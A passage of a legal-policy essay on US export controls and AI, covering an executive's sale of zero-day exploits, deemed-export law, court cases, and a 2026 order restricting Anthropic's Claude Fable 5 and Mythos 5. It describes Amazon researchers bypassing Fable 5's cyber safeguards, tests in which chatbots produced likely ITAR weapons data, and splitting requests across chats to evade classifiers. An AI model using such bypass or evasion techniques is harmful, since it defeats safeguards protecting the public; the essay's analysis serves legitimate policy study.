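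The news site Zero Day reconstructs the sales from court records in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Williams approached the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell the first tool for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. In December 2023 he signed a contract for $2 million, in line with a reward the broker had publicly advertised. He copied the code from Trenchant's offline networks in Washington and Sydney onto a portable drive, then removed anything that pointed to him or the company.

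The contracts generally provided for a payment once the broker had confirmed that the code worked, and further payments if it kept working. In one, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. A secret exploit can evidently hold its value for months, because defenders can't patch a flaw they don't know about. The delay of a few weeks may be enough for defenders, but it only starts to help once a defender knows of the flaw.

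Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, and it had Williams oversee the internal investigation. He signed another contract, for $500,000, in June 2025, although he knew the FBI was investigating. In August agents confronted him with the evidence and he confessed.

He pleaded guilty that October to two counts of theft of trade secrets. Each carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 or twice the gain or loss (Insurance Journal, 2025). Prosecutors asked for nine years. On 24 February 2026, Judge AliKhan sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison and three years of supervised release. She also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026).

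The contracts had promised Williams more than $4 million, though court records confirm only that he received over $1.3 million. He admitted costing his employer $35 million, and prosecutors wanted him to repay all of it. In May the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, which brought his total restitution to $11.3 million, according to Zero Day.

### Why the charge was theft

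To convict someone of stealing a trade secret, prosecutors must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant knowingly took it to benefit someone other than the owner. They don't have to show that it was dangerous or needed an export licence. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified "commercial products" and that no evidence showed Williams knew or intended that the broker would resell them to a government. Those points might have mattered under another law, but here the lawyer could use them only to ask for a shorter sentence.

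An export charge would have been harder to prove. The Commerce list omits exploits, so prosecutors would have needed another ground for requiring a licence, such as a restriction on the buyer or its customers. They could also have argued that tools made for intelligence and military operations were defence articles under ITAR. They might then have had to explain in open court what the tools did, and the government fought to keep part of the sentencing hearing closed. Prosecutors did not explain their choice when they announced the sentence. One of them came from the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, so they had presumably considered an export charge.

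The theft charge protected Trenchant's property, so it would not work against the engineer if she sold the broker the exploit that her model wrote. A charge of aiding a break-in would still need proof of knowledge or intent, and she might never learn what the broker did with the file. Williams found that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians.

Sanctions fill part of this gap. On the day of the sentence, the Treasury froze any American assets of Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies, and generally prohibited Americans from dealing with them. The State Department also sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which applies only where someone has stolen trade secrets. This was the Act's first use, according to Baker McKenzie's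 *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026). The Treasury relied on an older executive order.

Since that day, the engineer can't lawfully sell Operation Zero anything without the Treasury's permission, whether an exploit, a patch or a written description. The government doesn't have to classify the file or determine whether a model wrote it, but it does have to know who the buyer is. The sanctions also cover companies that the named parties own by half or more. They don't stop a broker the Treasury doesn't know about from buying, and Williams sold to Operation Zero for three years before the government named it.

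## Deemed exports and controlled information written by chatbots

The sanctions on Operation Zero cover named buyers, whatever they buy. Most export rules depend on the information as well as on who receives it, and they can apply even when nothing leaves the United States. Under US law, an engineer who explains a controlled technique to a Chinese colleague in a California office has exported it to China. If the colleague gets the same explanation from a chatbot, it is much less clear who has exported it.

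### Technology, release and publication

DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's export-control office, reproduces the EAR's definition of technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, so a conversation can be technology just as a blueprint can. If someone modifies the design of an existing item, information about the new design is technology too.

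For items on the control list, licensing mostly concerns technology "required" for the item, roughly the know-how that gives the item the property officials want to control. According to BIS's archived *Deemed Exports FAQs*, technology counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats the second kind, known as a deemed export, as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so a scientist born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. According to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*, the deemed export rule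 does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", who include refugees.

The deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs (object code). Suppose the engineer with the compression library works in the United States with a French colleague. She can give him the compiled exploit without exporting anything, but if she gives him the source code, or a detailed account of how to write it, she makes a deemed export to France. That export would not normally need a licence application.

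Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing. When it adopted this text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) explained that a brief look at a machine does not necessarily release the technology behind it, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. So a foreign employee who could open a folder of controlled drawings but never does has not received an export.

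These controls don't cover published information. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Libraries, open conferences, subscriptions open to anyone and public websites all qualify. Some encryption software and files ready for gun-making machines are exceptions. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the rule after a commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the post might not stay up for long. BIS left the posting of information that belongs to someone else to other laws.

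### Computing power as a service

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told one enquirer that renting out computing capacity over the internet is a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It added that a provider therefore need not ask customers their nationality.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this reasoning to foreigners who run American software on a server in the United States. The software stays on the server, so nobody exports it. But the user sends data and receives results, and BIS warned that "there may be export of technology" in that exchange. This warning matters more for chatbots than the rest of the opinion does, because people use chatbots to get text.

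The EAR do not control services as such, with narrow exceptions like help that an American knows will support certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. ITAR is stricter because it controls "defence services", which include giving a foreigner technical data about a weapon, whether in the United States or abroad.

### The professor and the drone data

John Reece Roth taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and owned a small share of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company that a former student helped run. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (2011), the company won an Air Force contract in 2004 to develop plasma actuators, devices for controlling small military drones in flight. Roth, a consultant on the project, knew from the type of funding that export controls would apply, and for the second phase he signed a subcontract that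 acknowledged them.

Roth nonetheless proposed a Chinese graduate student, Xin Dai, as one of his two assistants. His former student objected, so they agreed that an American student would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. The separation failed, and Dai got the project's weekly reports. When Roth tried to replace Dai with an Iranian student, the university's export-control officer looked into the project. Roth told her that the research was already public. She concluded that it was controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase on an upcoming trip to China.

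Roth went to China in May 2006 with a printed weekly report, a flash drive and a laptop that held project files. He also had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address. In 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence. Nobody had opened the files on the drive or the laptop in China, but taking data out of the country is an export even if no foreigner reads it. A release inside the United States occurs only if somebody sees the data.

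On appeal, Roth argued that the data were not military because the team planned to test the actuators on a commercial aircraft first. The judges held that ITAR covers every stage of a project whose goal is a weapon. Roth also argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data were on the Munitions List, but the court required them to prove only that he knew the export was unlawful. The court did not think this would trap innocent people, because only "educated parties with atypical access" to military secrets could commit the offence. That would be a poor assumption if a chatbot wrote weapons data for anyone with an account.

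### When public facts become controlled data

Roth's claim that his research was public failed because his data came from an Air Force project. Christopher Stagg, an export lawyer in New York, had no secret data. His firm wanted to teach people about ITAR at conferences and on its website, using examples drawn from published material about weapons, some of which would be combined or modified.

Two State Department statements worried Stagg. In a 2013 notice, the department said that someone who combines public data to apply them to a weapon will usually also draw on proprietary information, or end up with a compilation that is no longer public. In a 2015 proposal, which it never adopted, it said that information released without authorisation was not in the public domain. Stagg's firm sued, arguing that ITAR licensing was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The department could refuse a licence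 whenever it thought refusal "advisable", and the regulations barred the usual court review of its decisions. The panel in Bernstein's case had found similar faults in the encryption rules.

The Second Circuit held in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020) that the firm's plans needed no licence. Public facts remain public when someone presents them together, even if the government never authorised their release. Changing the typeface or cutting superfluous text makes no difference either. But the court said that weapons data would clearly need a licence if someone changed its technical content.

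Because ITAR did not apply to what the firm planned, the court threw out the lower court's judgment and dismissed the suit as moot. The firm formally lost, but the government can no longer demand a licence from it for those activities. The court did not decide whether ITAR licensing violates the First Amendment.

The court also declined to rule on the situation described in the 2013 notice, in which someone with the right expertise combines public facts to apply them to a weapon. This situation matters most for AI. A model that quotes three public papers one after another has only combined them, while one that calculates a dimension none of the papers gives has changed the content. Many useful answers fall between the two, because the model selects the few published facts, out of thousands, that fit together into a design. Howard Morland did much the same with the hydrogen bomb, and the judge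 in his case thought the result could be new. The government's position in *Stagg* also depended on the expertise of whoever combines the facts. With a chatbot, that expertise may belong to the model rather than to any person, which neither the notice nor the court considered.

### Weapons data from plain questions

The Law Reform Institute, whose president is the former State Department lawyer Tim Schnabel, tested whether chatbots produce controlled data. It worked with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items fall under ITAR. According to the institute's account in Just Security, they asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapon on the Munitions List. They asked directly, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely count as ITAR technical data in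 at least one category. The institute has not named the categories, to avoid showing others how to get the same data.

This is good evidence that the problem exists but poor evidence of its size. It depends on expert judgement of what the rules cover, and no agency has ruled on the answers. The testers wanted to know whether the models could produce such data at all, not how often they did. Nobody built anything from the answers, so some of the designs may not work. But people determined to get weapons data would not limit themselves to plain questions, and the institute cites research in which professional testers got past safety measures more than 70% of the time.

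The institute concludes that AI companies may already be exporters who need licences. It reasons that export controls apply to content regardless of who wrote it, that the company running the model is the exporter, that civil liability does not require fault, and that an answer to one user does not count as published.

### Content without an author

Neither the EAR nor ITAR requires controlled information to have a human author. A correct drawing of a missile part is equally dangerous whether it comes from a leaked file or a chatbot, so it would be strange to control only the file.

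But both sets of rules cover information someone needs in order to make or use a thing, and a wrong answer doesn't meet that need. An expert who has only the text could mistake a confident but false account of a radar component for controlled data. The government could reply that engineers' early drafts contain mistakes too, and that *Roth* applied ITAR to a project's earliest stages. But the reports in *Roth* came from a real project with a military goal. A chatbot's answer doesn't, so its legal status has to depend on the text alone. The institute is right about accurate answers, but it is unknown how many of the answers in its test were accurate.

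### Who exports an answer

Under the EAR, an exporter is the person in the United States who has a principal party's authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item abroad. The institute reasons that a user in China who asks for controlled data is the recipient, not the exporter. That leaves the AI company, which decides who gets an account and what safeguards the model has.

Advice on cloud computing from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) supports the opposite view. In 2009 BIS considered data that a foreign customer produces on rented American computers and then sends abroad. BIS thought the customer was the principal party because it got the primary benefit of the transaction. But a customer outside the United States cannot be the exporter, and the provider was not the exporter either unless it acted as the customer's agent. On this reasoning, controlled data can leave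 the country without anyone being the exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the logic hard to reconcile with normal export concepts, but BIS still listed the opinion on its website in August 2026.

A chatbot user also gets the main benefit of the answer, so an AI company could claim the same treatment. Its claim would be weaker, because BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations, and the facts here are very different. The cloud customer supplied its own data, and the provider could not see what program the customer was running. An AI company trains the model that composes the answer and can inspect both the question and the reply.

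Another objection comes from the definition of release. Anyone who causes a release, to themselves or to someone else, needs the same authorisation as an exporter. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a hacker who breaks into a database of controlled technology. The hacker, not the database's unwitting owner, is responsible for the release. A user who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards looks similar to that hacker.

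The hacking comparison does not fit a customer who asks a plain question and gets an answer, because he has not broken in and the company runs the service to answer him. The model also writes a new document on request, while the hacker's document was already in the database. The institute's case is therefore strongest for plain questions, the only kind it tested. It argues that deception by users would not automatically excuse the company, but BIS's own example gives the company a decent defence in such cases.

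The institute limits its claim to companies that both develop and run a model. Many chatbots belong to a business that pays to use someone else's model. The business then controls the user accounts, while the developer controls most of the safeguards. The EAR's definition does not make clear which of them would be the exporter.

### Liability without fault

The institute says that civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government need not show that the exporter acted knowingly or carelessly. This is less certain for ITAR. In *Stagg*, the Second Circuit noted that the civil penalty provision does not mention the exporter's state of mind, but expressed no view on whether the government must prove it.

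Under the EAR, liability depends on who caused the release. According to BIS's 2016 explanation, a person who uses a password or similar means to release technology without authorisation is liable even if he did not know it was controlled. Someone who merely stored the technology is liable only if he conspired with the person who took it or knew that a violation would follow. An AI company is therefore in a much worse position if it counts as the sender of a chatbot's answer than if it counts as the keeper of a database. The institute must win the argument about who the exporter is before it can establish strict liability.

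When the Second Circuit decided *Stagg*, the civil penalty for an ITAR violation was up to $1,183,736, and a chatbot might repeat the same violation for thousands of users. A wilful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to twenty years in prison, but prosecutors would need to show, as they did against Roth, that the defendant knew the export was unlawful.

A knowledge requirement also gives companies a reason not to test their models. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. A company that tests its model, finds that it writes controlled data and releases it anyway has created evidence for prosecutors that would not exist if it had never tested. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the threat of liability should make companies test more carefully. That follows if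 liability is strict, because ignorance is then no defence. Where the government must prove knowledge, the threat discourages testing unless regulators give companies credit for it.

### Is one person's answer public?

Anyone can open an account with a popular chatbot, ask a question and pass on the reply. The EAR treat information as published if it is available through a subscription open to any individual, and an AI company could argue that it sells such a subscription. It seems artificial to call an answer non-public if many other people could get the same one by asking.

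The institute replies that the model writes each answer for one recipient, which is not distribution to the public. BIS's position is that technology has not been released to a foreigner who could see it but has not. By the same reasoning, an answer that the public could request but has not requested is hard to call published. The company cannot easily rely on the difference between possible and actual access to avoid liability for unwritten answers, then ignore it when claiming that those answers are public. A magazine subscriber also receives an issue that already exists, whereas the model writes an answer only when a user asks for it.

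This reply holds only for answers that contain new information. If the model repeats information already on a public website, the EAR do not apply, even if the chat is private. A user who receives a new answer can usually remove it from the EAR's scope by posting it publicly, although this presumably would not excuse a violation the company committed when it sent the answer.

ITAR's exclusion is narrower. It lists particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and open conferences in the United States, and does not plainly include ordinary websites. Stagg's firm wanted the court to consider material from the internet, but the judges declined because the complaint had mentioned only bookshops and libraries. A model's word-for-word copy of a web page could be clearly exempt under the EAR but arguably not under ITAR.

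### Judging an answer in seconds

An AI company that opens an account for a foreigner does not thereby export every answer its model could write, because potential access is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes this point about outputs that do not yet exist. But the question of whether the company has made an export then arises again with each answer, and the model finishes an answer in seconds.

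To get it right, the company would have to determine what the answer contains, whether the same information is already public, and the user's location and citizenship. Software may help with the content. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* reports promising early results from language models that sort items into export categories, and calls for more tests with realistic inputs. But classifying an item from its description is easier than recognising controlled data in a long coding session or a piece of fiction. A user could also ask for parts of a design in separate chats, so that no single answer looked complete.

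Checking whether information is public can be harder still, because the company would have to search everything ever published and then decide whether the model had changed the technical content. To determine a user's location and nationality, the company relies largely on what the user discloses. Cloud companies had little reason to check nationality after BIS told them that they did not have to ask. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that Anthropic could not check it in June 2026.

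A company could instead make its model refuse whole subjects. The EAR and ITAR cover much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing, so the model would refuse to help students and ordinary engineers as well as spies. The engineers' foreign competitors could still use Chinese models that aren't subject to comparable American restrictions. BIS can relax a control when foreigners can get a comparable item elsewhere, but it does this item by item, and a foreign model can write about thousands of items.

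The institute proposes that regulators focus on the most sensitive technologies without demanding perfect filters, and that they consider what foreign models can already write. This is more realistic than checking everything, but it would leave a good deal of legally controlled information freely available.

Some existing rules work without such checks because they depend on what the exporter knows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that for more than thirty years the EAR's catch-all controls have covered even unlisted items when someone knows of certain weapons uses. A company that learns that a customer is designing a missile for one of those uses can carry out its duty without guessing everyone else's nationality.

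### The same answer in Canada, California and Russia

Suppose the model gives three users the longer answer about the compression library, which explains step by step how to turn a crash into control of the machine. That answer probably falls under entry 4E001.c. Assume that the AI company is the exporter and that the users are asking only out of curiosity and aren't responsible for repairing the library.

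An answer to the user who is a Canadian citizen in Canada leaves the United States, so it is an ordinary export. License Exception ACE covers private and government recipients in Canada, so the company needs no licence.

When the user is in California, the answer never leaves the country, so the rules depend on the user's status. Answering an American citizen or permanent resident is not an export, because neither is a foreign person. Answering a Canadian student is a deemed export to Canada, which ACE allows, but answering an Iranian student is a deemed export to Iran, which requires a licence because ACE does not allow it. The company no longer needs that licence if the Iranian student becomes a permanent resident of the United States. Because all of these people could share an internet connection, the company would have to check users' papers to tell them apart, including those of Americans,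 since it cannot know in advance who is foreign.

More oddly, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, so it would stop the Iranian student from receiving an explanation of how to write the exploit but not from receiving the compiled exploit itself. The exclusion made some sense when a compiled program taught its recipient little about the technology, but it makes less sense if the danger is that he will run the program.

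The company cannot use ACE for the user in Russia, because § 746.8 of the EAR does not accept that exception. Since 2022, the section has required a licence for any item on the control list that goes to Russia, so the company must get a licence or refuse. But if the user connects through a server in Canada, he looks to the company like the Canadian user. Whether the company would be liable for that mistake depends on the unsettled questions about fault and about who caused the release.

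If the answer contained technical data about a missile instead, ACE would not apply. ITAR requires authorisation for almost any transfer of such data to a foreigner, with some exemptions for close allies such as Canada. Even the answer to the Canadian would need a legal check before the model sent it, and the answer to the Russian would probably be forbidden.

### Why employees are easier to control

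AI companies also have foreign staff, who often use models before the public does. These early versions may be more capable than the public ones and lack some of their safeguards, so a deemed export is at least as likely. Companies can manage this risk with a technology control plan, an established type of document that sets out who may see controlled information and how the organisation will enforce that. For an AI company, the plan would include screening staff, logging what they ask internal models, limiting access to computers and rooms, training people in the rules and auditing the results.

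Universities, national laboratories and defence contractors have used such plans for years. They suit employees because an employer can check a person's immigration status once, decide which projects she joins, apply for a licence in her name and discipline her if she breaks the rules. A public chatbot has millions of users who can leave and open another account under a different name. The chatbot's provider could probably extend a plan to a business customer that verifies its own staff, but hardly to all its users.

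Even among employees, a plan works only if people follow it. Under a simple plan for Roth's project, the American student would work on the controlled data and the Chinese student, Dai, would be kept apart from it. An export-control officer later gave Roth clear warnings. Dai still received the data, and Roth took his files to China.

Licences can also take too long to obtain for safety testing. AI companies hire specialists, many of them foreign, to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the model gives a dangerous answer, showing it to a British evaluator in San Francisco may be a deemed export. Bloomfield and colleagues report that authorisation can take a month or more, while companies try to finish these tests within weeks. As a result, a company may leave out the foreign experts or test less thoroughly.

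The problem is often manageable for information under the EAR. Some biological technology can be shared without a licence with nationals of the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. BIS can also approve repeated transfers to named people over several years. Multiyear approval is also possible under ITAR, but the ITAR exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations that would let companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences.

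## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It lifted the order eighteen days later, before any court had ruled on it.

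### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters meant to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. Anthropic had been sharing its strongest hacking models through that project since April.

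Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier fight over military use of the company's models, which ended with the Pentagon labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Officials had also become uneasy about Glasswing. They approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about fifty more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the *Washington Post*, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

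Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

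On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

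Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards, because it had a short list of known users whom officials could vet. Fable 5 was for people officials didn't know, so the government had to be satisfied with what its safeguards would block.

### A worry about answers, a ban on accounts

The Amazon researchers had reportedly got Fable 5 to show "dual-use cyber capabilities" that it was supposed to withhold, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The danger lay in certain outputs, but Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves, so foreign users lost access even if they only wanted a contract summarised. Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was testing the models.

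The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, also pointed out that it did not stop an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have let an American criminal keep trying to get an exploit out of Fable 5 while barring a Canadian engineer from asking it for a patch.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that a hosted model gives users abroad "access to capability rather than possession of technology". This describes well why export law fits these services badly. But users also receive answers, which they can keep, copy and use after their accounts are closed.

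According to Anthropic, the answers in Amazon's report identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, included code showing how to exploit one. The government restricted the whole model because of these answers, although its own export control list largely does not cover such outputs. If Anthropic's description is accurate, Fable 5 could probably have sent the answers to users in most countries without a licence.

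### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and formerly its AI "czar", gave the administration's account the day after the order. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. He also said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

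Anthropic disputed the danger from the start. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. After two weeks of work with officials and Amazon, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its own tests had found the same vulnerabilities could be identified by less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model the company tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It named eight of these models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

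These tests cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, whereas Sacks was describing what somebody might get. A defender of the order could say that a hole in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same hole in a weaker model's, because it could expose greater abilities. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same underlying model, finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled people. But Anthropic also concluded that the bypass had exposed none of that extra ability, and the government has published nothing to show otherwise.

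Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, and both Amazon and the government could check the results against the original report. It also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, had examined the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had prompted the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

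Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He did not produce an evaluation. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about what the bypass revealed. It is harder to judge whether Amodei refused a reasonable request, since the only accounts come from the two sides.

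### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm alert, identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited:

- 15 CFR 744.22(b), part of the EAR. BIS may inform a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to military intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.
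- 50 USC 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act. The Commerce Department may place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

The first provision is why the order took the form of an "is informed" letter. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular buyers and often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This letter covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement based on that concern.

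The government could reply that a ban limited to Russia would be easy to evade, because a Russian intelligence officer would pose as, say, a Canadian customer. That is a fair reason to distrust anonymous accounts but a weak reason to bar Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company already knew. Lutnick exempted those employees two weeks later for Mythos 5.

Section 4817 explains the order's breadth better because it isn't tied to a list of countries, but it comes with procedural duties. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood the Act to require before he treated the models as an emerging technology. Kessler later said that no interagency review had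 taken place and that "is informed" letters don't require one. That may be true of a letter under section 744.22, but it doesn't show that Commerce can skip the process when it relies on section 4817. Commerce seems to have used section 744.22 to act quickly while relying on section 4817 for the order's breadth.

Both grounds also assume that a model is an item the department can control. Under the EAR, technology must be necessary for some other item, and Lutnick never named one for Fable 5. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces it to at least 1996, long before models like Fable 5 existed. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive those.

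Finally, Commerce had to treat the use of a model as an export, which was hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing. The best reply may be that repeated access could transfer much of a model's ability through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would persuade a court. The deemed-export rule leaves out compiled programs, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it doesn't explain why an engineer checking one library should need a licence.

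The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exclusion for published software because anyone could use Fable 5. That argument looks weak, since subscribers could put questions to the model but never had a copy to pass on.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because of the First Amendment. The letter also seems to have the faults that the panel in Bernstein's case found in the encryption rules. The House members had to ask what criteria Commerce would use to grant a licence or restore access, and how long a decision would take.

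### Models or answers

Rozenshtein offered the government a better theory than the one it used. Writing on 15 June, before the letter was public, he argued that officials really wanted to control particular outputs, such as those that might help an adversary mount a cyberattack. Such an output could be "technology" if someone needs the information to develop or use hacking tools that the EAR already cover. This theory avoids the problem of remote access. The model stays on Anthropic's servers, but its answer reaches the user, so something has clearly been released.

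Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and Harvard Law Review used its text to answer him. Lutnick had required a licence for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". He had not mentioned individual outputs or said which controlled items they might help someone build. A ban on users also restricts answers the model hasn't yet written, although BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

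Rozenshtein described a power the government might have, and Harvard Law Review showed that Lutnick had not used it. Commerce could easily fix the objection about wording by writing a new letter that names the outputs. No redrafting can fix the objection about unwritten answers, because a person who hasn't asked for anything hasn't received anything.

Commerce could achieve most of its aim without restricting who uses the models. It could require Anthropic to get a licence before sending, say, working exploit code to a foreigner, and let the company work out how to comply. Export licensing normally works this way, with the exporter seeking permission before shipping. If Anthropic didn't trust its filters, it might still cut off foreign users, but that would be the company's decision.

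Section 744.22(b) might support a version of this order. It applies to any item subject to the EAR, so it could cover the compiled exploit, which the control list omits. The order would have to concern military intelligence users in the named countries, and it would do little unless Anthropic could recognise them. Mayer Brown mentions that BIS could instead work out which technical features make a model worrying, then publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Every developer would then know the threshold, though the control would again apply to models.

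An order that named outputs would be easier to defend under export law but harder to defend under the First Amendment. Lutnick could say that his letter did not concern what Fable 5 told anyone. A ban on descriptions of software flaws would have restricted them for their content, and a judge might well have applied strict scrutiny.

### The classifier

Anthropic got Fable 5 back on the market by changing which requests the model would answer. The company already used classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests roughly into benign, ambiguous and harmful. A request for a chain of exploits counts as harmful, while a request to look for vulnerabilities counts as ambiguous because defenders do this every day. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block both kinds, along with some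 requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin that Anthropic had made much wider than for any earlier model.

In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had bypassed only the safety margin, the harmless requests that its safeguards block as a precaution. The more of these requests a developer blocks, the more barriers testers can get past and report to the government as safeguard failures. This creates an awkward incentive to block fewer of them, since a rival that answers the same requests openly has nothing to bypass.

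Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the few cases that get through, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also stops innocent requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how much more often. With hundreds of millions of users, even a small rise would interrupt a lot of work.

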